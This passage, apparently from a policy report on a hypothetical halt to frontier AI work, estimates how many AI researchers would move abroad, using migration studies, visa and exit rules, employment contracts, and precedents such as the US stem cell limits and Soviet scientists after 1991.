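Anthropic's figures suggest that a departing researcher whose main skill is writing code is worth less than before, because a foreign lab with a good AI system can get much of that work done without hiring anyone. The researcher also loses access to the old employer's internal systems. If those systems had almost doubled the researcher's speed, moving to a lab with no AI help would cut the researcher's output by almost half. The actual loss would be smaller, because foreign labs have their own AI systems and a halt might leave existing American systems available abroad.

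Epoch AI's results suggest, however, that a few people who invent methods or can tell when a result is wrong could help a foreign lab more than they could have a few years ago. AI doesn't yet replace them, and since it can do much of the engineering, each of them can direct more work than before.

In the invented example of large-scale training, suppose AI agents find the four missing settings ten times as fast but don't shorten the two wasted large runs. The outside lab, working through its problems one at a time, then needs 6.2 months instead of eight. The engineer who knows only the settings now saves it about six days instead of two months. The engineer who knows how to avoid the large-run faults still saves it six months, nearly the whole delay.

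## How often researchers change country

Few AI researchers who work in the United States leave in an ordinary year. The best available figure is a little over 2% a year, and it covers only researchers of Chinese origin. Any estimate of *D*, the share of a halting country's researchers who would leave and continue frontier work elsewhere, has to start from a rate like this and then allow for the new reasons a halt would give people to leave.

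### Ways of counting moves

The most direct way to measure how often researchers change country is to choose a group, wait several years and look up where they are. This gives a true rate, because the analyst knows how many people could have moved as well as how many did. The method misses anyone who arrived after the start, and it counts people who left and came back in between as never having moved.

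Analysts can also compare the affiliations on a person's successive papers. This works for hundreds of thousands of people at once, but, as in the DeepSeek data, it loses those who stop publishing and can confuse people who share a name. Many moves are also gradual. *Gao Huajian and the China Talent Returnee Question*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, describes prominent scientists who had worked with Chinese institutions for years before they returned, some of them with posts in both countries. An analyst relying on their papers could date the move years too early or too late.

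Stay rates measure the share of a country's foreign graduates who remain there, usually using government surveys. They leave out people who finished their education before arriving. They also cover mainly people with doctorates, who make up 5% of international AI graduates in the United States, according to Good Authority's *Is the U.S. losing top tech talent and global competitiveness?*. Master's graduates make up 79%, and nobody knows how many of them stay.

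Finally, newspapers list moves that somebody noticed. These lists are useful when a few individuals matter a great deal, but they cannot be used to calculate a rate because nobody knows how many people could have been on them.

### One hundred researchers, six years later

Sheehan and Zhuang tracked the 100 people in MacroPolo's sample of NeurIPS 2019 authors who had a first degree from China and were at an American institution that year. In 2025, 87 were still at American institutions, 10 were at Chinese companies or universities, and 3 were at institutions in other countries.

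Of the 87 who stayed, 41 work for companies, 40 are professors, and six are finishing doctorates or have temporary research posts. Many moved from universities to companies during the six years. More than half of the 41 work for one of seven large technology companies, including Google and Nvidia. Three of the 87 have founded their own companies.

Of the ten who went to China, five became professors at leading universities, two founded companies, and two took senior jobs at large technology companies. *D* includes only people who continue frontier work, and few professors have enough chips for that. So perhaps four or five of the original 100 moved to China and could have worked on frontier models there, which is less than 1% a year.

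Yang Zhilin, one of those few, returned to China in 2023 to found Moonshot AI. Moonshot has raised more than a billion dollars, and many American start-ups now build on its Kimi models. Even a low departure rate can matter a lot to the halting country if the wrong person leaves.

### From 87% to a yearly rate

With only 100 people, the 87% is uncertain. The simple margin-of-error formula becomes less accurate for shares close to 100%, so statisticians often use a corrected version, the Wilson interval:

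(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

Of the 100 researchers, 87 stayed, so the true share is probably between 79% and 92% (95% confidence interval). The range should be a little wider because some of the 100 were co-authors and may have made similar choices.

If the same proportion left every year for six years, the yearly departure rate was

1 − 0.87^(1/6) ≈ 2.3%.

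Ten of the 13 leavers went to China, so moves to China account for about 1.8 percentage points of the annual departure rate. Using the ends of the Wilson interval gives total departures of 1.3% and 3.9% a year.

The rate may well have changed during those years, but the study compares only two dates. If all 13 had left in the last two years, the rate at the end would have been nearly 7%. Departures may have been unusually low at first because China restricted travel during the pandemic. Even after it reopened in 2023, flights between the two countries stayed below 30% of their earlier number.

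### How far today's lab staff resemble this group

Nearly half of the researchers who stayed are professors, and many of the rest work for companies where most research is unrelated to frontier models. A professor with a permanent post has more to lose by moving than an engineer several labs want to hire.

Everyone in the group was already in America in 2019, which gave them at least six years by 2025 to get permanent residence, buy a home or start a family there. Someone who joined a lab in 2024 straight from a doctorate may have done none of these things.

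The group also provides no direct evidence about the roughly two thirds of NeurIPS authors in America who don't have a Chinese first degree. And the data record researchers' institutions rather than their locations, so someone who transferred to Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing could still count among the 87, even though they would be outside the country under a halt.

### Foreign graduates who stayed

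Older studies of graduates give similar rates. CSET found that around 90% of international students with an American AI doctorate took a job in the United States, and that more than 80% stayed for at least five years. Rates were above 90% for students from China, India, Iran and Taiwan, and around 75% for Europeans. By CSET's count, about nine in ten Chinese graduates through 2018 stayed for five years, which implies that 2.1% left each year. This is close to the 2.3% for the NeurIPS group, although the periods covered overlap only partly.

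Europeans may leave more readily because they have attractive jobs and few political worries at home. If so, a forecast covering only Chinese researchers would omit some of the people most likely to leave, many of whom would go to countries other than China.

Long-term figures for all sciences come mostly from a government survey of people with American doctorates. About 77% of the 178,000 foreigners who earned science and engineering doctorates in the United States between 2000 and 2015 still lived there in February 2017, according to OODA Loop's *Opportunities for Advantage*, which quotes CSET.

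People who have moved abroad are less likely to answer such a survey, which makes the stay rate look too high. Suppose 70 of 100 graduates had stayed and 30 had left. If 70% of the stayers answered but only 45% of the leavers, there would be responses from 49 stayers and 13 or 14 leavers, and the measured stay rate would be 78%. Survey staff try to correct for this, but it remains a serious problem. In the 2019 round, so many Chinese and Indian graduates failed to answer that CSET could not produce reliable rates for either country.

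### Tracing scientists through their papers

*A Quarter of US-Trained Scientists Eventually Leave* (Shvadron, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses publication records instead of a survey. It starts with about 800,000 American doctoral dissertations in science and engineering from 1980 to 2019, nearly all of those written, and uses software to find each graduate's later papers through 2024.

Matching people by name was the main difficulty. When an East Asian name on a dissertation matched the name on a paper, the same person had written both only about 6% of the time. So the software also compared the subjects of the dissertation and the paper, and checked whether the paper's author had written with or cited the graduate's supervisor. The researchers tested it on people who had entered their own publications in ORCID, the public registry. About 97% of the links it made were correct, and it found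 86% of the true links.

They counted graduates as having left when most of their papers came from foreign institutions for two years in a row. Checked against the job histories in ORCID, 85% of the moves this rule detected were real, and it caught about 80% of all real moves. These errors nearly cancel out. If they were the same throughout the data, a measured departure rate of 25% would mean a true rate of

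25% × 0.854 ÷ 0.805 ≈ 26.5%.

By this measure, about 10% of graduates had left after five years, 20% after ten and 25% after 15. Each year, a little over 2% of those remaining left in the first decade, and about 1.3% in the next five years. The slowdown supports the idea that researchers become less mobile as they settle.

Over 40% of graduates in civil and industrial engineering left the country within 15 years, compared with 20% to 30% in AI and fewer than 20% in biotechnology. The researchers used a language model to sort the dissertations by technology. The AI graduates they could follow for 15 years had finished by 2009, so few of them had trained in the methods behind today's models.

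These figures include Americans, who made up more than half of the graduates. The number of graduates who left within 15 years was about half the number of foreign graduates. If everyone who left had been foreign, about half of the foreign graduates would have left, so the true share is lower than that. The share of Chinese graduates who left could still be much lower.

The method covers only graduates with at least five papers, and someone who moves to a foreign company and stops publishing appears to have stayed. It would easily miss an AI researcher who left for a secretive lab abroad.

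| Group | Share who left | Yearly rate if constant |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese-origin NeurIPS authors at American institutions, 2019 to 2025 (Sheehan and Zhuang) | 13% in six years | 2.3% |
| Chinese graduates with American AI doctorates, through 2018 (CSET) | about 10% in five years | 2.1% |
| All foreign graduates with American AI doctorates (CSET) | under 20% in five years | under 4.4% |
| Graduates with AI-related American doctorates, including Americans (Shvadron and colleagues) | 20% to 30% in 15 years | 1.5% to 2.4% |

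The rates for Chinese researchers are similar even though the studies sampled different people and used different methods. About 2% seems a sound estimate for an ordinary year, but the rate could be twice that for some other nationalities.

### Whether the best people leave

The formula for *D* assumes that those who leave know as much as those who stay. Shvadron and colleagues found that the stayers were slightly stronger on average. Over their first five years, they published 2.5% more papers, and each paper received 3.7% more citations from other scientists and about 10% more from patents. It is unclear whether better scientists chose to stay or being in America helped them.

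Sheehan and Zhuang, by contrast, describe the ten people who returned to China as very high-impact. Times Higher Education's *Top scientists lead growing exodus of Chinese academics from US* (2026) also reports that returning academics are often among the strongest in their fields. Both views can be right, because hundreds of ordinary leavers can pull the average down even if a few exceptional ones do most of the important work.

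Patent citations also give some idea of how much a country gains when a scientist moves there. Patents from the new country made up about 2% of worldwide patent citations to papers these scientists wrote before moving, and about 10% of citations to papers they wrote afterwards. American patents still accounted for about half. However, these figures cover published science, which American companies were free to use. Under an American halt, those companies could not use new work on frontier training, so a lab abroad would have less competition in applying what its new staff discovered.

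### Famous returns and the rate of return

Several well-known people have recently gone to Chinese companies. Besides Yang, they include Yao Shunyu, who was at OpenAI and is now at Tencent, and Wu Yonghui, who left Google DeepMind for ByteDance in 2025. People like these are relevant to a halt because they have worked inside leading labs. It is much less clear whether their moves show that researchers are changing country more often.

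Media lists of returning scientists are poor evidence of a trend. The South China Morning Post's *10 scientists and experts who have left US and UK for China* (2026) selected people whose stories had appealed to the newspaper's readers. Only a few work in AI, and the others include a black-hole physicist and a neurobiologist who studies smell. A New York Post tally, reprinted in *China lures away at least 105 American scientific minds* (2026), counts moves in every science since 2024, and nearly half of those in the past year were in biotechnology and medicine.

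If the NeurIPS 2025 authors whom the Carnegie Endowment could not trace resemble those it could, about 3,100 authors in total were Chinese-origin researchers in America. At a rate of 1.8% a year, about 55 of them would move to China annually, though the rate is uncertain enough that anything from 30 to 100 is plausible. A journalist could therefore list 50 returning AI researchers every year even if the rate had not risen.

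Times Higher Education also describes a Stanford study of 1.2 million scholars, in which the number of ethnically Chinese scientists whose affiliation changed from a foreign institution to a Chinese one rose from 31 in 2004 to 1,409 in 2022. The rise is real, but it covers all sciences and all foreign countries, and many more Chinese scientists were abroad by the end of the period. Calculating a return rate would require dividing each year's returns by the number of people who could have returned.

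The Economist's count of Chinese-origin authors with a foreign graduate degree is better evidence that the rate is rising in AI. It found that 12% of such authors were back in China in 2019 and 28% in 2025. If the 88% still outside China in 2019 had returned only as fast as the 100 researchers did, about a tenth of them would have gone back in six years, bringing the share to about 21%. Newer graduates therefore probably return more often than older ones did, though the small size of the 2019 sample could account for part of the gap.

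A Chinese doctoral student in Texas similarly estimated, in a Nikkei Asia article that KrASIA republished, that about 30% of the AI researchers the student knew were returning to China. This is only one person's impression, but if it is roughly right, recent graduates would be the most likely to leave during a halt, and a rate based on researchers who arrived before 2019 would be too low for them.

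### High retention with a weaker pull

Sheehan and Zhuang found high retention but also warn that the United States is attracting a smaller share of China's best researchers. There is no contradiction, because keeping people and attracting them are separate flows. If 2.3% leave each year, then

next year's stock = 0.977 × this year's stock + arrivals.

A country could stop attracting researchers and still have a high retention rate. If nobody joined a group of 100 researchers, 87 would be left after six years, and the group would take 30 years to shrink by half. Two or three people joining each year would be enough to replace those who leave.

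Chinese-origin researchers are still moving to America. The share of Chinese-origin NeurIPS authors who were in America fell from 56% in 2019 to 21% in 2025, but the conference accepted four times as many papers in 2025 and a larger proportion of its authors came from China. If the number of authors grew in line with the number of papers, there were about three times as many Chinese-origin authors in America in 2025 as in 2019. Some of the additional authors were already in America in 2019 but had no paper at the conference that year.

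The number of arrivals could still fall soon. IANS's *China struggles to lure foreign AI talent despite incentives* (2026) cautions that many of the researchers in the 2025 count decided years earlier to study or work in America, before the latest visa restrictions and cuts to research funding. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society, a think tank, told Times Higher Education that a shortage of new doctoral students may eventually hurt America more than the departures do.

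If arrivals did fall, the Chinese researchers in American labs would gradually become an older and more settled group. A halt several years from now might then cause a smaller share of them to leave than a halt today would.

### What researchers say would make them move

In 2020, Zwetsloot, Feldgoise and Dunham used a yearly census that asks new graduates whether they intend to stay in the United States. They found little evidence that the country had become less attractive to foreign graduates in general or to Chinese graduates in particular. Past studies found that such answers correlate strongly with what people later do. But these graduates answered when they could continue their work in America.

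The 2021 survey *Skilled and Mobile* asked 524 published AI researchers what influenced their decisions about where to live. Professional opportunities were the most common answer, ahead of lifestyle and culture, the political climate and personal relationships. A halt would remove some of the professional opportunities that now keep researchers in a country.

China also offers more than it did when those researchers answered. A Chinese student at Princeton considering a job at ByteDance told Nikkei Asia, "I can work on the frontier of AI development back in China, too." Lee adds that some Chinese researchers feel prejudice limits their careers in America. In a 2021 survey that Sheehan and Zhuang cite, 42% of university researchers who identified as Chinese felt that the American government had racially profiled them.

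Researchers still earn more in America, though people disagree about how much more. Lee says Silicon Valley often pays two or three times as much as large Chinese technology companies, while Damien Ma of the Carnegie Endowment considers pay at Chinese AI companies fairly comparable. Researchers who return to China may also face more bureaucracy and political constraints, and some lose their foreign collaborators.

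No survey seems to have asked AI researchers what they would do if their country made frontier work illegal. Such a survey would be fairly cheap to run, and would be most useful if it distinguished researchers who would leave to continue that work from those who would stay and do something else.

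## What helps or stops a researcher who wants to move

Suppose an engineer with a Chinese passport works at a frontier lab in San Francisco on an H-1B visa and is considering a job at a lab in Beijing, while a friend at DeepSeek is considering the opposite move. Each needs permission to leave, the right to live and work in the other country, and an employer with enough chips. Even if both governments allow the move, contracts and family may keep them where they are.

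### Permission to leave

The United States does not require exit permits, and ordinary researchers at private companies do not need a government agency's approval to travel abroad. However, export law can restrict the technical information they take with them.

A researcher at DeepSeek may need official approval even for a holiday abroad. Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* reported in May 2026 that people doing advanced AI work at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed official consent to travel abroad. China has held the passports of academics, public employees and state-company executives for years, but it had not applied such controls so widely in private companies (Nusca, 2026, *China restricts travel for top AI talent*). Employers are also asking senior researchers to hand in their passports, a practice that began at DeepSeek, according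 to The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms*. By late September, the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives also needed approval, even for short trips, and officials planned to add more people over time (The Business Times, 2026, *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent*).

All four articles rely on Bloomberg's reporting from anonymous sources, so they do not independently confirm one another. It is also unclear how many people the limits cover, or whether officials choose those people by seniority or role.

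The published rules are narrower. A new Chinese regulation took effect on 15 September 2026. Article 4, translated in Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026), lets ministries stop citizens who break export-control or technology-trade rules from leaving China if the violation may endanger industrial or technological security. The article sets no maximum length for such a ban, whereas bans for the other offences it covers last from six months to three years. Officials must normally give written reasons and explain how to challenge the decision. They don't have to if doing so might affect national security, so some people could learn of a ban only at the airport.

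Lawyers disagree about how far Article 4 goes. Song and Guan, of the Chinese law firm Han Kun, conclude that officials may stop people only for an actual violation, not solely because of their occupation or employer. *《出入国管理に関する国務院の規定》* (2026), a note by the Japanese export-control organisation CISTEC, treats the article as a clear legal basis for stopping anyone who might threaten national security, even if they have broken no specific rule. The wording supports Song and Guan. China's internet regulator has tried to reassure ordinary travellers that the measures target illegal cross-border activity, according to ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026). Human Rights Watch's *China* (2026) objects that the decree gives officials more room to bar people arbitrarily.

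However, researchers could break the rules quite easily. Song and Guan advise companies to ask whether even a conversation could count as a transfer of controlled technology, and to review the case of any employee who plans to join a foreign competitor. They also note that an employer holding a public official's travel documents is legally different from an exit ban. The difference would hardly matter to the engineer at DeepSeek, who could not fly abroad in either case.

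Moving a company out of China doesn't necessarily protect the people who run it from exit bans. Manus, an AI company that began in China, had moved its headquarters to Singapore, and Meta had agreed to buy it for $2 billion. CISTEC dates the reported exit ban on Manus's chief executive to March 2026, months before the new regulation existed. In April Chinese officials told Meta to undo the purchase, and Nusca reports that they kept Manus's co-founders from leaving the country. By August Manus was preparing to operate independently again, according to CNA's *AI firm Manus to resume 'independent' operations after China blocks Meta deal* (2026).

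This could also affect the engineer in San Francisco, who can enter China freely on a Chinese passport but might not be able to leave. Rules that keep researchers in China may therefore discourage others from returning. Damien Ma, the director of Carnegie China, told a Singaporean newspaper that "carrots are more important than sticks" for keeping talent.

### If an American lab stopped its work

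The effect of a halt on researchers in America would depend on their immigration status:

| | American citizen | Permanent resident | H-1B worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lab dismisses them | Can stay | Can stay | Has up to 60 days to find a new sponsor, change status or leave |
| They work abroad for two years | Can return at any time | May lose residence unless they arrange a re-entry permit first | Needs an employer and a valid visa to return |
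| They come from China and want to work there | Needs a Chinese visa and work permit | Needs neither, if still a Chinese citizen | Needs neither, if still a Chinese citizen |

Only the top right entry could force people out, though a halt on frontier training would not by itself end anyone's job. If a lab moved its H-1B workers to permitted research in the same occupation, they could normally stay. The lab could not put them on unpaid leave for the duration of the halt, because an employer must keep paying H-1B workers even when it has no work for them. If it dismissed them early, it would have to offer to pay their reasonable travel costs home.

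A dismissed machine-learning engineer could be sponsored by a bank or a hospital group as well as by another frontier lab, and could start work as soon as the new employer had filed its petition. Finding a sponsor within the 60 days would be much harder if several labs dismissed thousands of people in the same month. Even then, many of those who left the country might return home to do other kinds of work, and would not count toward *D*.

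Permanent residents and citizens would have more time to decide, but the two groups would give up different things by leaving. A permanent resident who spent years in Beijing might not be allowed back into the United States. A naturalised American from China could return at any time but would be a foreigner in Beijing, because China doesn't recognise dual nationality. Song and Guan write that Chinese people who settle abroad automatically lose their Chinese citizenship when they choose to take another.

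### Getting into the United States

A researcher at DeepSeek who wanted to move to America would need a visa. A proclamation that President Trump signed in May 2020 bars Chinese graduate students and researchers from entering on student or exchange visas if they have ties to institutions that support China's "military-civil fusion", its policy of using civilian technology for the armed forces. It doesn't cover undergraduates or people who come on an H-1B, so it mainly reduces the number of future researchers. It can also keep out students already in America if they visit home and need a new visa to return.

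Companies usually hire foreign engineers on H-1B visas, of which the government awards 85,000 a year (Gulf News, *Trump govt proposes $103k fee for skilled worker visa*, 2026). In August 2026 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) proposed adding a fee of $103,265 to the existing fees for each new petition that counts toward this limit. A federal judge had ruled a similar charge unlawful two months earlier (Stan, *Trump wants a $103,265 fee on new H-1B visas*, 2026). DHS says the new fee is meant to help pay for the immigration system (*Fee for Certain H-1B Petitions*, 2026). If companies still used all 85,000 visas, it would raise about $8.8 billion a year. The public had until late September to comment, and employers do not owe the fee unless DHS issues a final rule.

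The fee would fall mostly on newcomers, because the proposal covers every petition subject to the H-1B limit. Someone who already holds an H-1B at one company can usually move to another without counting toward the limit again. Universities are exempt from the limit, so they could still hire foreign researchers without paying. But a company would normally have to pay to hire one of those researchers from a university, or to sponsor a foreign student for a first H-1B.

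A frontier lab that pays its researchers millions could easily afford the proposed $103,265 fee, but a small start-up might hire someone else. Well-known researchers can also apply for an O-1 visa, for people of extraordinary ability, which has no annual limit and is not covered by the proposal. The fee is therefore unlikely to keep the most experienced researchers out of American labs, but it could reduce the number of young researchers who gain experience there.

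### Getting into China

China tried to recruit scientists from abroad long before it restricted AI researchers' travel. Its best-known programme, the Thousand Talents Plan, began in 2008 and offered bonuses, housing and research money to foreign scientists and to Chinese scientists who returned. Since October 2025, young foreign scientists and engineers have also been able to apply for a K visa, which does not require an invitation from a Chinese employer. The Straits Times describes recruiting the world's best scientists as a national priority for China, at a time when the American government has made it harder for companies to hire foreigners.

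Few foreigners worked in China in the Carnegie Endowment's 2025 sample, though the visa is too new to have affected that count much.

Nobody seems to have asked foreign AI researchers systematically why they don't go to China, but several obstacles are obvious. Most teams work in Chinese, and the state blocks many foreign websites. A newcomer would have few foreign colleagues, and Chinese labs have less reason to accommodate foreigners because Chinese universities supply so many graduates. The exit ban for technology violations applies only to Chinese citizens, but CISTEC notes that officials can stop foreigners suspected in criminal cases from leaving, which might include cases about export controls.

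Most of these obstacles would matter little to the engineer in San Francisco, who speaks Chinese and needs no visa to work in China. China's failure to attract foreigners is therefore weak evidence about how many Chinese researchers would return during an American halt. It is better evidence about whether Indian, European and American researchers, who make up most of the workforce affected by a halt, would move to China.

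### Other destinations

Several other countries offer visas that would suit an experienced AI researcher:

| Destination | A likely route | Job offer needed? | Possible employers |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Global Talent visa | No, but usually an endorsement | Google DeepMind in London |
| Canada | Global Talent Stream work permit | Yes | Cohere in Toronto |
| European Union | Blue Card, in most member states | Yes, above a minimum salary | Mistral in Paris |
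| Singapore | Overseas Networks & Expertise Pass | No, if past pay or achievements are high enough | Research institutes, offices of foreign companies |
| United Arab Emirates | Golden Visa | Not for every category | Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi |

Someone with years of experience at a frontier lab would usually find it harder to get the same kind of work abroad than to get a visa. Google DeepMind does frontier research in London, but it belongs to an American company, so an American halt might apply to it. Cohere and Mistral train their own large models with far less money than the leading American labs have. Singapore has strong universities but little large-scale model training. The Emirates have money and big data centres, but rely on American chips that need export licences.

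### An employer with enough chips

*D* also depends on how many newcomers foreign labs could employ. If they have useful frontier jobs for at most *J* newcomers, and the halt stops *N* people, then

*D* ≤ *J* ÷ *N*,

however many would like to go. Suppose a halt stopped 5,000 people, and ten foreign labs each had as many researchers as the 356 authors on DeepSeek's papers. If every lab grew by a fifth, they would take in about 710 newcomers, and *D* could not exceed 14%. Apart from DeepSeek's 356, these numbers are invented.

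The labs could hire faster than this, but new staff need chips for their experiments. If a lab doubled its researchers without buying more chips, each would have half as much computing power. Chinese labs have the most frontier jobs outside America, but American export controls have limited their supply of advanced chips since 2022. New companies would have even more trouble, because they would have to raise money and find chips before training a large model.

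A low limit on the number of recruits is only partly reassuring. Foreign labs would choose people who had the knowledge those labs lacked, so 700 recruits might bring much more know-how than 700 average researchers. A lab short of chips might gain most from someone who knew how to train a good model with fewer chips.

### Contracts and trade secrets

An engineer in San Francisco could probably leave a job within days. Most American employees can quit without notice, and California does not enforce non-compete clauses, which forbid people to work for a rival for a period after leaving. Some other states enforce them. English courts uphold non-competes if they are reasonable, and notice periods of several months are common for senior staff in Britain. In China, employees must normally give 30 days' notice, and companies may impose a non-compete of up to two years on senior staff and others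 who know their secrets, provided they pay compensation each month.

Unvested shares are often a stronger reason to stay. Companies typically grant shares that vest in stages over four years, so someone with a $4 million grant who left after 18 months would give up $2.5 million. A halt could weaken this incentive just when the country most wanted its researchers to stay. If the company's shares lost 80% of their value, leaving would cost only $500,000, which a foreign lab could easily match.

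Trade-secret law applies wherever the researcher goes, though it is hard to enforce abroad. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. Ding had copied thousands of pages about Google's AI chips and data centres to a personal account while secretly working with Chinese technology companies. Ding had also applied to a Chinese talent programme.

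Trade-secret law protects documents and code better than tacit knowledge. Copying files leaves a record, and prosecutors could show the jury what Ding had taken. It is much harder to prove that someone used a secret they remembered, or even to separate that secret from the general skill that every employee may take to a new job. The main federal trade-secret law also does not let judges forbid people to take a job. Judges can attach conditions, but only if there is evidence, beyond the person's knowledge of the secrets, that they are likely to misuse them.

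### Family, language and pay

A researcher with a partner and children needs a move abroad to work for all of them. The partner may not be allowed to work, or may have a career that doesn't transfer. Children who have grown up in California may not read Chinese well enough for a school in Beijing. Family can also be a reason to return, for example when ageing parents in China need care. If the reported limits on relatives applied to the family of the engineer at DeepSeek, the engineer could not send a spouse and children abroad first and follow later.

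Language limits where most researchers without a Chinese background could move. They could work in English in London, Toronto or Singapore, and at many labs in continental Europe and the Gulf, but would find it much harder to join a team in Hangzhou.

Frontier researchers can often afford to take a pay cut, and a foreign lab that badly wanted someone might pay more than their old employer. The Emirates do not tax salaries, but American citizens must file American tax returns wherever they live and may owe American tax on what they earn in Abu Dhabi. Someone who has already made a fortune from shares in an American lab may care more about the work than the salary, and a foreign lab with plenty of chips could tempt them more than a bonus would.

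## What researchers did when governments restricted or stopped supporting their field

In an ordinary year, about 2% of Chinese-origin AI researchers in America leave, but that rate is a poor guide to how many would leave if their work became illegal there. No government has banned the main work of a field as large and well paid as AI. Some governments have withdrawn funding from a field, banned a small field, or forbidden their citizens to help another country in a field, and economists have studied what the researchers did next.

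### American limits on stem cell research

In 1998 scientists first isolated human embryonic stem cells, which can develop into any type of cell in the body. Obtaining them usually destroys an embryo. On 9 August 2001 President Bush limited federal funding to research on existing cell lines (populations of cells that laboratories keep growing). *Policy Considerations for States Supporting Stem Cell Research* (Levine, 2006) notes that Bush spoke of more than sixty such lines but that only 21 had approval five years later. Researchers could still work on newer lines with private or state money, and in 2004 California's voters approved $3 billion for stem cell research.

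Roger Pedersen, a prominent researcher, chose to leave the University of California, San Francisco for Britain before Bush announced the policy, and gave political uncertainty as a main reason. A long public debate about halting AI could also prompt people to leave before any law passed.

In autumn 2005 Levine surveyed 365 American stem cell scientists, and a few months later 1,029 biomedical scientists in less controversial fields. Among heads of laboratories, 34% of the stem cell scientists thought they were likely to leave their institution within three to four years, compared with 21% of the others. However, many had another American university in mind. Stem cell scientists in states with restrictive laws put their chance of leaving about one point higher on a ten-point scale, after Levine allowed for age, tenure and other differences. Only about a third of the stem cell scientists Levine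 contacted replied, and those thinking of leaving may have been more likely to reply.

Levine's *Research policy and the mobility of US stem cell scientists* (2006) found that heads of stem cell laboratories were 5.3 times as likely as laboratory heads in other fields to have had a job offer from abroad in the past year, according to excerpts in California Stem Cell Report's *Hard Data* (2006). About 12% had offers both from abroad and from within the United States. If these figures come from the same 208 or so laboratory heads as the other survey results, 12% is only about 25 people. BioEdge's *Are Stem Cell Scientists Migrating?* quotes Levine's warning that there were too few foreign offers for firm conclusions, and points out that not everyone who gets an offer moves. The offers may also have had little to do with US policy, since universities everywhere wanted people in a fashionable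 new field.

Few of these scientists seem to have left the country. Publication records from 1998 to 2008 show a rise in moves abroad in 2003, but it was small enough to be chance and reversed within a couple of years. By then California was offering many of them a way to continue their work without emigrating, which no state could do under a national AI halt.

*Science policy and the geographic preferences of stem cell scientists* finds that researchers preferred countries with permissive rules, but that China appealed mainly to American scientists of Chinese background. Similarly, in AI, China has recruited many returning Chinese researchers but few foreigners.

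### What happened to the work

*Growing Stem Cells* (Furman, Murray and Stern, 2012) tracked papers instead of researchers. It counted the later papers, from the United States and elsewhere, that cited 16 important early papers on human embryonic stem cells. It did the same for papers on RNA interference, a way of switching off genes that scientists developed at about the same time and that the policy did not affect.

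Suppose, with invented numbers, that American papers building on the stem cell work doubled while foreign ones quadrupled. If American and foreign papers on RNA interference had grown equally, the whole gap would be attributed to the stem cell policy, and American output would be 50% below the expected level.

By this method, American output was 51% below the expected level in 2001, 59% below in 2002 and 2003, and 29% below from 2004 to 2007, although there was no measurable gap in 2007 itself. Researchers at the top universities recovered almost completely, apparently because they could find other money. The shortfall was also smaller for papers with foreign co-authors than for purely American ones.

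The figure for 2001 is suspiciously large. Bush announced the policy in August, and Furman and colleagues assume that a project takes six months to a year to produce a paper. This research also had no federal grants to lose. The researchers attribute the early decline to uncertainty after the 2000 election, but other countries may have started faster. If so, the policy caused less of the later gap too.

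Vakili, McGahan and colleagues (2015), in *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States*, found no significant effect on total American output. Americans contributed to 34% of the world's papers on human embryonic stem cells between 1999 and 2010, about the same as their share of papers on RNA interference and slightly more than their share of other stem cell research. The two results can be reconciled because only 42 of the 1,847 papers in this count appeared in the field's first five years, so even a severe early fall would hardly change the total.

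Many American researchers worked with colleagues in countries with fewer restrictions. Almost 30% of American papers on these cells had a foreign co-author. The Americans chose partners in permissive countries 3.9 times as often as partners in restrictive ones, compared with 1.5 times in the other two fields. Vakili and colleagues also cite interviews in China, India and Brazil in which people described American reluctance as an opportunity for their own countries. A halt might similarly encourage foreign governments to spend more on AI, which would create jobs for researchers who left.

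### Changing topic instead of country

A researcher whose work becomes illegal or hard to fund can switch to a related topic. Fred Gage of the Salk Institute in California, who studied how embryonic stem cells become brain cells, told a reporter, "I'm limiting my effort in this field." He could still have worked on unapproved cell lines, but The Scientist's *Bush and Science at Loggerheads* explains that this required private donations and a separate laboratory with its own staff and equipment.

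Other stem cell research was an obvious alternative, since the new restrictions did not cover adult and animal cells and many laboratories already used several kinds of cells. Furman and colleagues decided against using this research as their main comparison because they thought the policy had probably increased it by leading researchers to switch.

The best evidence on legal bans comes from ten countries with tight limits, including Germany, France, Italy and Japan. Vakili and colleagues write that such countries typically made research on human embryonic stem cells illegal but allowed work on other stem cells. From 1999 to 2010 these ten produced 28% of the world's other stem cell papers and 11% of those on human embryonic cells. If they would otherwise have had the same share of both, the shortfall was

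1 − 11/28 ≈ 61%.

Using their 25% share of papers on RNA interference as the baseline instead gives a shortfall of 56%. So more than half of the expected research did not happen in the countries with tight laws. Some of it may have moved abroad with the researchers, but these countries kept a large share of research in neighbouring fields, so there was no general exodus of biologists.

This comparison probably makes changing topic look too easy, because the field was new and many of the missing researchers had never entered it. Choosing a different topic at the start of a career is much easier than abandoning one after ten years. AI researchers, however, could take most of their skills with them. Someone who keeps large training runs stable could work on models for weather forecasting or drug discovery, as long as those models stayed below the legal limit.

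People who change topic do not add to *D*, but they might still weaken a halt by finding another way to the same result. In 2006 Shinya Yamanaka and Kazutoshi Takahashi, working in Japan, turned ordinary mouse cells into cells that behaved much like embryonic ones. Their method was welcome because it reduced the need for embryos. But if researchers working on permitted AI systems found a much cheaper way to train powerful models, their discovery could undermine a halt.

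### Soviet scientists after 1991

When the Soviet Union broke up, its scientists lost most of their funding and gained the freedom to leave at about the same time. Some went months without pay. Nobody had banned their work, and they could usually continue it abroad.

In *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians*, Borjas and Doran identified 12,224 Soviet mathematicians from their publications. After the collapse, 1,051 of them (8.6%) emigrated, including 336 who went to the United States. The true share of working mathematicians was higher, because the 12,224 seem to include anyone who had published a single paper since 1970, and some of those people must have retired or died by 1992. If only half were still working, about 17% emigrated. The count of emigrants also leaves out those who never published again, but they would not count toward *D* either.

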